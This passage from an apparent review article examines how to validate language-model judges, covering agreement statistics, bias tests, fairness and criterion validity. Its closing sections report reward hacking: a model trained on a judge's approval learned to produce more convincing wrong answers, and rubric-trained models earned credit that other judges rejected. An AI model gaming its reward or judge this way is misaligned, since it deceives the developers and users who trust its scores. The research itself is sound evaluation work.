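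$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \bar{\kappa}_{\text{human}}}{\mathrm{SD}(\kappa_{\text{human}})}$$

A judge is "human-like" if $z$ lies between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if $z$ is above 1. Of the 54 models, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both steps. Four of those 27 were super-consistent.

This test compares the judge with individual people, which avoids the problem with majority labels. But the standard deviation is based on only three kappas, one for each pair of people. One careless annotator would lower the average and widen the spread, and both changes make it easier for a mediocre judge to pass. The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Han and colleagues report a human average of 0.801, yet a judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a $z$ of −0.04, which implies an average of about 0.78.

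The minimum correlation of 0.80 sounds stricter than the 0.70 in the 2012 rule for essay engines, but the judge only has to match the average of three people. The three annotators agreed at about 0.79. If we treat that as the reliability of one person's scores, the reliability of their average is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} = 0.92$$

A judge that barely passes therefore has a squared disattenuated correlation of 0.80²/0.92, or 0.70, which is ETS's general minimum. ETS asked for 0.80 from the opaque engine in its hypothetical low-stakes test. The best of the 54 judges had a correlation of 0.88 with the human average, so its squared disattenuated correlation would be 0.84.

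Many researchers report only the percentage of matching verdicts, which looks better still. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges. One benchmark was MT-Bench, a set of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 85% of the votes, but its kappa was only 0.51.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.77. The judges' trouble with ties may explain much of the rest, because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them.

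### Comparing judges and people on equal terms

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of human baseline matters. They reanalysed three sets of software engineering ratings, which covered code summaries, code readability, and commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change). For a fair baseline, they compared each person with the median of the other raters, as earlier studies had compared the judge with the median of all raters. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters.

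| What people rated | Judge and median rating | Individual raters | One person and median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Whether the message explains why the code changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, disputed messages only | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

In every row, the judge appears to beat people if we compare it with agreement between individuals. Against the fair baseline, it scores lower in the first two rows and has a small, statistically insignificant lead in the third. In nine such comparisons over whole sets of ratings, the best judge from the original study always scored below the human baseline, although the difference for readability could be due to chance.

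Looking only at disputed items is also misleading, because raters whose disagreement determined the selection are bound to look bad next to anyone whose ratings played no part in it. He et al. showed this by replacing the language-model judge with a person. On disputed summaries of Java code, that person beat the human baseline by 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 in the same test.

Newer models didn't consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64 when judging whether commit messages explained why the code changed, while the much older GPT-4 scored 0.75. The newer models were given prompts that earlier researchers had selected for the older judges, which may have put the newer models at a disadvantage.

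### Labels that are noisy or divided

In that study, six people rated every commit message. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages for how well the message described the change, and to 21% for the explanation. Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but some may be legitimate. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater interprets the instructions. It gives examples from ratings of toxicity, helpfulness, factuality and relevance.

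The classical theory of test scores doesn't distinguish the two cases. Suppose half of all raters find a joke harmless and give it a 1, while the other half find it demeaning and give it a 5. The human true score is 3, a rating nobody would give. A judge that returned 3 would have no error under PRMSE. Hiring more raters would make the average more precise but wouldn't settle what "demeaning" means. Researchers would have to clarify the instructions or report how raters' opinions divide.

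Other researchers have developed statistical tests of whether a model can replace human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one that needs only a modest number of labelled examples, and found that models such as GPT-4o could sometimes replace human annotators. Their test assumes that the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops that assumption. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each item, replaces one of those labels with the model's, and compares agreement among the resulting labels with agreement among the original human labels. The test supports the replacement if agreement is statistically no worse with the model's label included. About 100 items are often enough.

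These tests are better than a rough comparison of two kappas because they match the conditions and allow for chance. But a judge can still score better on them by sharing people's mistakes. In the version of the example where the raters also like long words, two raters correlate at 0.83 with each other and machine B correlates at 0.91 with each of them, so replacing a rater with machine B would make the panel agree more.

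Researchers can also keep an imperfect judge and correct their results for its errors. Suppose it accepts a share $t$ of the answers that deserve acceptance and a share $f$ of those that don't. If it accepts a share $q$ of all answers, the true share of good answers is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured how often Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors when checking whether short science answers contained certain claims. It marked 99.9% of the claims that were in the answers as present, along with 10.4% of those that weren't. If it marked 59% of the claims as present in a new set of answers, correcting for both error rates would give an estimate of (0.59 − 0.104)/(0.999 − 0.104), or 54%.

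The correction works only if the error rates stay the same. Suppose the answers come from a model that writes more convincing near misses, so the judge accepts 20% of the missing claims. The old rates would then give a corrected figure of 59%, although the true share is still 54%. The correction also inherits any flaw in the human labels used to estimate the error rates, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*.

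### Test statistics that describe the answers instead of the judge

Researchers have also started borrowing reliability statistics from educational testing. Zhu shows how three of these statistics can mislead. He constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, so he knew which claims every answer contained. Haiku gave usable verdicts on 180 of the answers and was wrong about 4.7% of the claims.

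The first statistic, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient (KR-20), measures whether the items on a test rank people consistently. Here, it shows whether answers that contain one claim on the checklist tend to contain the others. It was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct labels, so a judge that never made a mistake would have received the same unimpressive value. For $K$ claims with an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, a standard version of the coefficient is

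$$\frac{K\bar{\rho}}{1 + (K-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{10 \times 0.098}{1 + 9 \times 0.098} = 0.52$$

Both $K$ and how strongly the correct labels correlate across claims depend on how the answers and the checklist were written. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

The second statistic, the dependability index, depends on the pass mark and lies between 0 and 1, so readers can easily mistake it for the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions. Haiku made the right decision on 90% to 96% of the answers, depending on the pass mark, but its index was only 0.52 to 0.74. The index for the correct labels was 0.54 to 0.68.

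The third statistic, Livingston-Lewis accuracy, treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer list and estimates how often a decision based on the sample would match one based on the whole list. That approach suits an exam whose questions change every year better than a judge with a fixed checklist. The statistic gave the correct labels an accuracy of only 0.75 to 0.85.

A 2026 paper by Choi and colleagues also uses the 0.70 threshold, treating a reliability below it as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu criticises this because reliability partly depends on how much the rated texts vary. He recommends calculating every such statistic for the correct labels as well, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects each checklist item. In his data, five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer would know which ones to rewrite.

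PRMSE avoids some of these problems, and researchers use it to evaluate language models that grade students. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports it alongside QWK, partly because it allows for errors in human scores. It does not seem to be widely used for judges of AI output. The closest equivalent is probably Human-Ceiling Agreement, proposed by He and colleagues. A judge gets 0 if it agrees with people no better than scores drawn at random according to how common each score is, and 1 if it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

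A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction of the true score, so its scale is not interchangeable with that of Human-Ceiling Agreement. Human-Ceiling Agreement also gives disputed items less weight. In the ratings of how well commit messages explained a change, disputed messages made up 50% of the items but 17% of the weight. This helps keep human noise out of the result, but it also means that a judge's score will drop little if it handles the hardest cases badly.

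### Does the verdict change when the quality changes?

In essay scoring, ETS also asks what information an engine responds to. Chen and colleagues adapt this idea to language-model judges by testing them with small edits to a text. The construct is whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widen a claim's *scope*, for example by changing one river basin to all river basins. Others increase its *strength*, for example by deleting "may". A third group changes only the formatting, tone or word order. A good judge should change its verdict when the scope or strength changes, but not after edits in the third group.

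One language model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked them. Three people then labelled all 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. Chen and colleagues used only the edits that a majority of the three read as intended, and tested judges from other model families. Without the human labels, the test might only have shown whether models agree with each other about what counts as overclaiming.

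The test produces two measures. *Invariance*, $S$, is the chance that the judge's verdict $J$ stays the same after an edit that preserves the quality, and *sensitivity*, $R$, is the chance that it changes after an edit that alters the quality:

$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(x')\big), \qquad R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(x'')\big)$$

Here, $x$ is the original text, $x'$ is a version with the same quality and $x''$ is one with a different quality. A judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity but no invariance, so neither number is very informative alone. Researchers had already found both faults in neural essay-scoring models, which could be "overstable" or "oversensitive". Chen and colleagues know of no earlier study that measured both properties in judges.

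Each judge gave a graded score, and the cutoff for a changed verdict was chosen so that invariance was at least 0.90, to make the comparison between judges fair. The table shows four of the seven judges and the average of all seven.

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Sensitivity to scope | Sensitivity to strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
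| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average of seven | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept the same verdict after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it. Their verdicts did partly track the construct, since they changed about six times as often after these edits as after superficial ones. But removing a hedge changed the verdict only 21% of the time, which would be a serious weakness in a judge that checks scientific summaries for exaggeration. An ordinary agreement study could easily miss this weakness, because few pairs of real summaries differ only in a hedge such as "may".

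All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and the best did six times as well as the worst, so leading models may do considerably better. The test also covers only one construct. A judge may detect a change but treat it as too small to alter the verdict, in which case the low sensitivity partly reflects the cutoff.

Chen and colleagues had planned to include edits that made sentences longer without changing the claim, but dropped them because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the claim had stayed the same. Leaving these edits out also makes invariance easier to achieve, and means the test doesn't show how the judges react to padding.

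### How much can surface form explain?

Chen and colleagues also checked the human labels and other benchmark labels that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple programs to pick the better of two answers using only superficial information, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Set of answer pairs | Labels that the surface-only programs reproduced |
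|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

A judge that matches 85% of the MT-Bench votes is only about 18 points better than programs that can't understand either answer, though this comparison is rough because the two studies may have treated ties differently. Agreement with these votes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when compared with a coin toss. The comparison doesn't prove that the judge relies on surface form, just as a correlation with essay length doesn't prove that a rater counts words. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting such a baseline next to every agreement figure.

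RewardBench shows that surface clues are hard to remove. Its designers tried to keep judges from succeeding by picking the longer answer, but this made the shorter answer correct in 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench does better because it presents every answer in three styles, so style reveals less about which answer is right. The clues also seem to differ between sets. In the two cases where Chen and colleagues could test a program on a different set from the one it learned from, kappa was only 0.11 and 0.16.

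### Position, length and style in recent judges

Position bias persists in some recent models. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without this bias would choose each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro departed from half by less than 0.005. GPT-5.4 departed by 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.094, so they chose one position about 58% and 59% of the time, respectively. The small Qwen 3 8B had the largest departure, at 0.192. Its verdicts were almost identical from run to run, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so repeating the same comparison would not have revealed the bias.

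Harder questions can make a language-model judge more sensitive to the order in which it sees two answers. The median share of verdicts that flipped when the answers were swapped rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers. Developers can run every comparison in both orders and count a flipped verdict as a tie, which removes the advantage of one position but leaves those pairs undecided.

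The evidence on length is more reassuring, though harder to interpret. In all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, much lower than earlier studies had suggested. Norman and colleagues used only one prompt, however, and warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared. As with essays, some preference for length may be justified, so a correlation of zero could be a sign of overcorrection.

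Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a much stronger link to length in a different setting. People and three leading models, used as judges, rated how verbose 25 language models were. The judge models' ratings correlated 0.87 with the number of words in a model's answers, and the human ratings only 0.44. It seems that the judge models rated length, while people considered whether the words were necessary.

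However, most of the difference may come from noise in the human ratings, which had a reliability of just 0.31. ETS's correction for rater error raises their correlation with word count from 0.44 to 0.79 (0.44/√0.31), not far below the judges' 0.87. All these figures are uncertain because there were only 25 models, but they show how researchers can mistake unreliable human ratings for a fault in the judge.

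Style seems to affect judges' verdicts less than position does, at least in simple tests. The seven judges in the study by Chen and colleagues changed their verdicts after 3% of formatting edits, 5% of changes in tone and 8% of changes in word order. Controlling for such features may still leave a bias that several judges share. Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, and the first correlation did not disappear when he controlled for length and formatting. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant, so it suggests a shared bias but doesn't establish one.

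### A judge that answered a different question

A judge can follow its instructions well and still give researchers the wrong answer. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, describes how this happened in his own work. He had teams of three AI agents plan a trip and gave one agent in each team the wrong destination. A judge then counted how many of six facts each message contradicted. When the agents could read each other's messages, the contradiction rate rose from 28.9% to 55.4%. He concluded that the wrong information was spreading through the team.

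But the judge counted any statement that was incompatible with a fact. An agent that wrote "the booking agent says Lisbon, but our task says Barcelona" had noticed the error, but the judge still marked it down for mentioning Lisbon. The researcher wanted to know how often agents believed false information, and the judge's count also included cases where they mentioned it without believing it.

Rodrigues therefore had three other models relabel 1,832 messages from the experiments. They distinguished wrong values that an agent asserted from those it only attributed to someone else. These are the results for teams of Claude Haiku agents planning a trip:

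| Share of facts | Agents worked separately | Agents read each other's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Wrong value only attributed | 14.8% | 36.9% |
| Either | 27.3% | 47.3% |

The original increase of 26.5 percentage points became a decrease of 2.1 points (95% confidence interval −4.6 to +0.4). Of the 50 messages from teammates exposed to the wrong destination, none asserted it and 49 attributed it to someone else.

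Checking agreement would probably not have revealed the mistake. When Rodrigues combined the two kinds of wrong value, the new labels had a kappa of 0.71 with the original judge's. If he had asked people to flag every incompatible statement, they might have agreed with the judge just as well. For the same reason, agreement between several judges is limited evidence that they measure the right quality. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends validating model outputs against human judgement, but notes that combining several human and machine judges does not prove that any one of them is valid.

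The new labels also need checking, because they too come from language models and Rodrigues has not yet collected the human labels he planned. Only ten trials in this comparison let the agents read each other's messages. In later trials with Claude models as judges, asserted errors fell by 5.1 points when he counted only those that both judges identified, but rose by 1.6 points when he counted those that either judge identified. The original claim no longer has good support, but a few agents may still have adopted the wrong destination.

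### When the quality is human preference

Agreement with people is a defensible test of a judge if the construct is human preference itself. A company that wants to know which of two answers its users would choose does not need a deeper standard of quality. The users' choices are direct examples of what the judge should predict, whereas an essay rating is only an indicator of writing skill. If users prefer long answers, the judge should favour them too.

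This defence works for a narrow claim, and only if the voters resemble the users, there are enough of them to show where opinion is divided, and the answers they compare resemble those the judge will see later. If useful answers tend to be longer, a judge could predict votes well by choosing the longer answer, but it would fail once a developer padded bad ones. The company could test for this by padding some answers and showing both versions to people and to the judge. If only the judge chooses the padded version, it is predicting something other than preference.

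The defence fails when researchers present preferred answers as more accurate ones. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human votes, with a kappa of 0.47 compared with 0.51 for the best judge. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify correct answers, it ranked twentieth, with a kappa of 0.28 compared with 0.88 for the best judge. A company that chose this judge because it predicts people's preferences reasonably well would have a poor way to check whether its own model's answers are true.

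## Are language-model judges tested against outside criteria, for fairness and for the effects of their verdicts?

Some researchers run these tests on language-model judges, but such tests are much rarer than agreement studies. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI agents, notes that researchers typically validate a judge by its agreement with people or with other judges. It also compares the judge's scores with the agents' success at their tasks.

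In one respect, an outside criterion is easier to find for a language-model judge than for an essay engine, because many questions that people ask language models have known answers, while nobody can look up a student's true writing skill. But developers mostly need judges for questions without known answers, and a judge that recognises correct arithmetic may still be poor at rating medical advice.

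### Choosing the best of several answers

In *best-of-N selection*, a model writes several answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers. Each prompt had four answers with reference scores from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored each answer individually on a scale from 0 to 100.

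The judge's scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would find acceptable. Landesberg also calculated the *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\bar{O}_{\text{judge}} - \bar{O}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{O}_{\text{best}} - \bar{O}_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $\bar{O}$ is the average reference score of the answers chosen by the judge, by random choice or by a perfect selector. The judge's recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

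Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get better answers from every model, and the judge and the reference scores largely agreed on which ones. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the overall correlation breaks down as

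$$0.53\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + 0.27\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} = 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47$$

The 0.53 is the correlation between prompt averages, inferred from the other numbers. A judge that couldn't rank answers to the same prompt could therefore still reach 0.41. Similarly, if developers pooled essays from fifth and twelfth graders, an essay engine could look good without being able to rank the students within either grade.

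Ties made the results worse, as GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the comparisons. When Landesberg asked it directly which of two answers was better, recovery in that easier task rose from 21% to 61%. But direct comparisons did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with four answers.

Judges also differed widely. On a smaller sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 and a recovery of 69%, while Llama 3.3 70B had 0.31 and 19%. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier project. If a language model produced them, judges related to it would have an advantage. The gap between overall and within-prompt agreement also appeared on mathematics problems with objectively correct answers, so it doesn't depend on the reference scores.

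*Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate at picking a verified result from a group than at comparing it with one alternative. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the judge has to rank the right answer above more alternatives. If a judge ranks the right answer above any given alternative 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will rank that answer above all of four alternatives only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

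### Do better judges train better models?

Developers also use judge scores as *rewards*. The model in training writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of answers that scored high. The quality of the finished model is then an outside criterion for the judge.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Each judge was used to train a copy of the same small model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

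Across all the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, benchmark accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained models. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when they counted a verdict as correct only if the judge's stated reason also matched a reference explanation. This improvement rests on only a handful of judges, two of which the researchers had trained to give matching reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and checked the matches.

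*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a weaker link between its scores and training results. The benchmark could identify poor reward models, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave similarly good results. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to help if they came from a different base model than the one being trained. The evidence for a judge therefore depends partly on which model it will train, much as the evidence for an essay engine depends on who takes the test.

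### Do verdicts predict what users do?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, used purchases as the criterion. (A different Chen and colleagues tested judges with edited scientific claims.) On a Chinese matchmaking platform, human consultants tried to sell memberships to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 60 of their sales conversations on seven dimensions, and 25 of these had ended in a purchase.

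| Score | Rank correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing the conversation | 0.35 |
| Remembering earlier details | 0.02 |
| All seven dimensions, equally weighted | 0.27 |

With so few conversations, the true correlation for the overall score could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. In an earlier pilot with 14 conversations, higher scores tended to go with worse outcomes, largely because the pilot mixed human and AI consultants. Giving more weight to pacing and none to memory raised the overall correlation to 0.35, but the researchers tested the new weights on the same conversations they had used to choose them.

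They attribute the near-zero correlation for memory to the rubric, arguing that memory doesn't matter for sales. But a judge that measured memory badly would also produce a correlation near zero, so human ratings of memory would be needed to tell which explanation is right. Purchases are also a debatable criterion, because a pushy consultant may sell more memberships and a good conversation may help a parent decide not to buy one.

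Experiments on users can provide stronger evidence, but they don't always test the judge. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service that used a judge to check short explanations of why it recommended a title. In a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members, those who saw the explanations watched 0.2% more unfamiliar titles and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. Because the control group saw no explanations, the experiment shows that explanations helped slightly, but not that the ones the judge scored highly helped more than others would have.

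A high success rate doesn't always show that a judge can tell better work from worse. Some companies sell judges that predict which of two web page designs will do better with customers. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that published collections of such tests contain mostly cases where the new design won. A judge that always picks the new design can therefore be right 75% to 85% of the time, like the essay machine that gave every student in class B a 3. The study's most promising method had an inconclusive result on new data.

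### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Fairness studies of essay scores compare groups of people. When a judge rates the outputs of models, the closest equivalent is to test whether it favours its own answers or those of related models. A biased ranking can mislead its users and harm the companies whose models the judge underrates, though a low score does no injustice to the model itself.

It is hard to tell whether a language-model judge unfairly favours its own answers, because a strong model's answers may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a "gold" judgement of an answer's quality from the score that the judge gives its own answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that gets a question wrong will probably also have trouble recognising the right answer, whoever wrote it, so a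 vote for its own wrong answer may be a mistake rather than favouritism.

They control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for a wrong answer over a better one, the remaining favouritism is

$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

On mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 31% and other models' wrong answers 36%, so its apparent favouritism was not real. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own answers by 23 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but that figure is based on only 58 questions. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 10% of the measured self-preference remained after the correction.

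This resembles comparing writers with equal true scores in essay research. The match is imperfect because one wrong answer can be much better than another, especially on open-ended tasks. For those tasks, Roytburg and colleagues relied on other language models to decide which answers were worse. Some models also have a large bias, even though the average is small. Still, the study suggests that earlier work greatly overstated self-preference.

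A judge's scores may also depend on what it is told about authorship. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges rate selections in a task with no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Developers can avoid this particular bias by hiding the author.

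### Does a judge favour related models?

Hiding the author may not be enough if models from the same family write in similar ways. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families judge one another's answers to 194 prompts, producing 9,312 verdicts. Each model judged only other models' answers, whether from larger or smaller models in its own family or from models in other families.

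The table shows the average support each family received, where 0.5 means winning half of its comparisons.

| Family | From its own judge | Its own judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

Comparing the scores that different judges gave the same family separates favouritism from the quality of that family's answers. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges gave their own families the same advantage, 7.6 percentage points, and the advantage across all four families ranges from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing the first two columns of numbers instead makes the Qwen judge look very biased (0.160) and the Yi judge not at all (−0.004), but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. This second measure correlates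 0.95 with the quality of a family's answers.

The result held when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgements of quality on 248 pairs of answers. Familiarity may explain some of the favouritism. Text by a related model was more predictable to the judge, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimate by 61%. But the judges were weak, matching the human consensus on only 57% of the pairs and reversing 55% of their verdicts when the answers changed places.

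Results for newer judges are less consistent. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges of explanations written by four models. Each judge gave its own model a slightly higher accuracy score than the other judge did, but this pattern did not hold for description quality. Both judges ranked the four models in the same order on accuracy. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares the judge's average score with the average human score for each model family, which is close to the standard check for essay engines.

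### When verdicts affect people

Language-model judges also rate people's writing, and their verdicts on models affect the people who use those models. If a judge's scores serve as the reward in training and undervalue good answers in one language, the trained model could become worse for speakers of that language.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model on prompts in several languages. The reward models' accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained models' performance, while their accuracy on a multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. Translating an ordinary benchmark into more languages may therefore reveal little about how well a judge serves their speakers. But the study did not test whether judges give lower scores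 to equally good answers in some languages, as a fairness check in the testing sense would require.

Judges can also be tested for fairness across dialects of the same language. Researchers could ask speakers of a dialect to write the same answers in both the dialect and the standard language, then have people who know both varieties confirm that the paired answers are equally good. If a judge consistently gave the dialect versions lower scores for reasoning, it would be penalising the form of the language, as human essay raters sometimes do. This test only makes sense if the judge isn't supposed to rate use of the standard language.

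Choosing a judge by its agreement with the majority can also disadvantage people whose work divides experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. Three language-model judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. Two of the examiners tended to read the rules the same way, so a judge that followed the third would agree less with the panel's average, and selecting judges by agreement would rule it out. If the third examiner's reading is legally sound, the selected judge will apply the majority's reading of an open question as if it were settled.

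### How verdicts change rankings

Even a modest bias can change the order of a leaderboard. Awuni and colleagues measured an average favouritism of 6.7 percentage points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard. AlpacaEval used different models and judges, so this comparison shows only scale. In their own study, changing the mix of judges changed 18.5% of the results.

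In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) estimated how much GPT-4, as a judge on MT-Bench, favours answers in a particular position, longer answers and models from its own company, and tried to remove these effects from its verdicts. The own-company estimate, 0.411 on a logarithmic scale, would give such a model a 60% chance of beating an equally good rival. The corrected and uncorrected rankings disagreed on the order of about 10% of pairs of models. But they published no margin of error for the own-company estimate, and the correction raised the scores of models from the judge's own company, although removing favouritism should lower them.

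The harm also depends on how developers use a verdict. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) argues that validity is a property of the judge and the rule that uses its score, taken together. A judge that agrees with people 60% of the time does little damage if it only breaks ties between acceptable answers, but is dangerous if it can overrule a correct consensus. Similarly, an essay engine's bias matters most when the engine scores alone.

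### When models train against the judge

Studies of a language-model judge normally use answers that models wrote before being trained on its verdicts. That training changes the answers in whatever direction raises the reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems with known answers. A small Qwen3 model answered the problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained on those verdicts.

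Before training, 20.9% of the answers were right. The judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, so it accepted

$$0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 71.6\%$$

of them overall. After training, it accepted 93.8%, but only 20.2% were right. The model had learned to write more convincing wrong answers.

Correcting for the judge's known error rates would not have helped, because training had changed them. With the original rates, the corrected share of right answers would be

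$$\frac{0.938 - 0.651}{0.964 - 0.651} = 92\%$$

when the true share was about 20%. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy then rose by three percentage points and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth barely changed.

Using more judges helped only partly. When judges from three model families all had to approve an answer, they still accepted 55% of the wrong ones after training, up from 44% before. Making the judge commit to its own solution before using the given answer worked much better, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. This method requires a question with one checkable answer and a judge that can usually find it.

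Zhou deliberately made the task harder by having the model answer without its usual reasoning, which kept accuracy low. With reasoning, the gap between the judge's approval rate and the model's actual accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is rarely wrong can gain little by exploiting the judge.

Similar failures occur in tasks without a single right answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the answers against the same criteria. The table shows the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected, weighted by importance.

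| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

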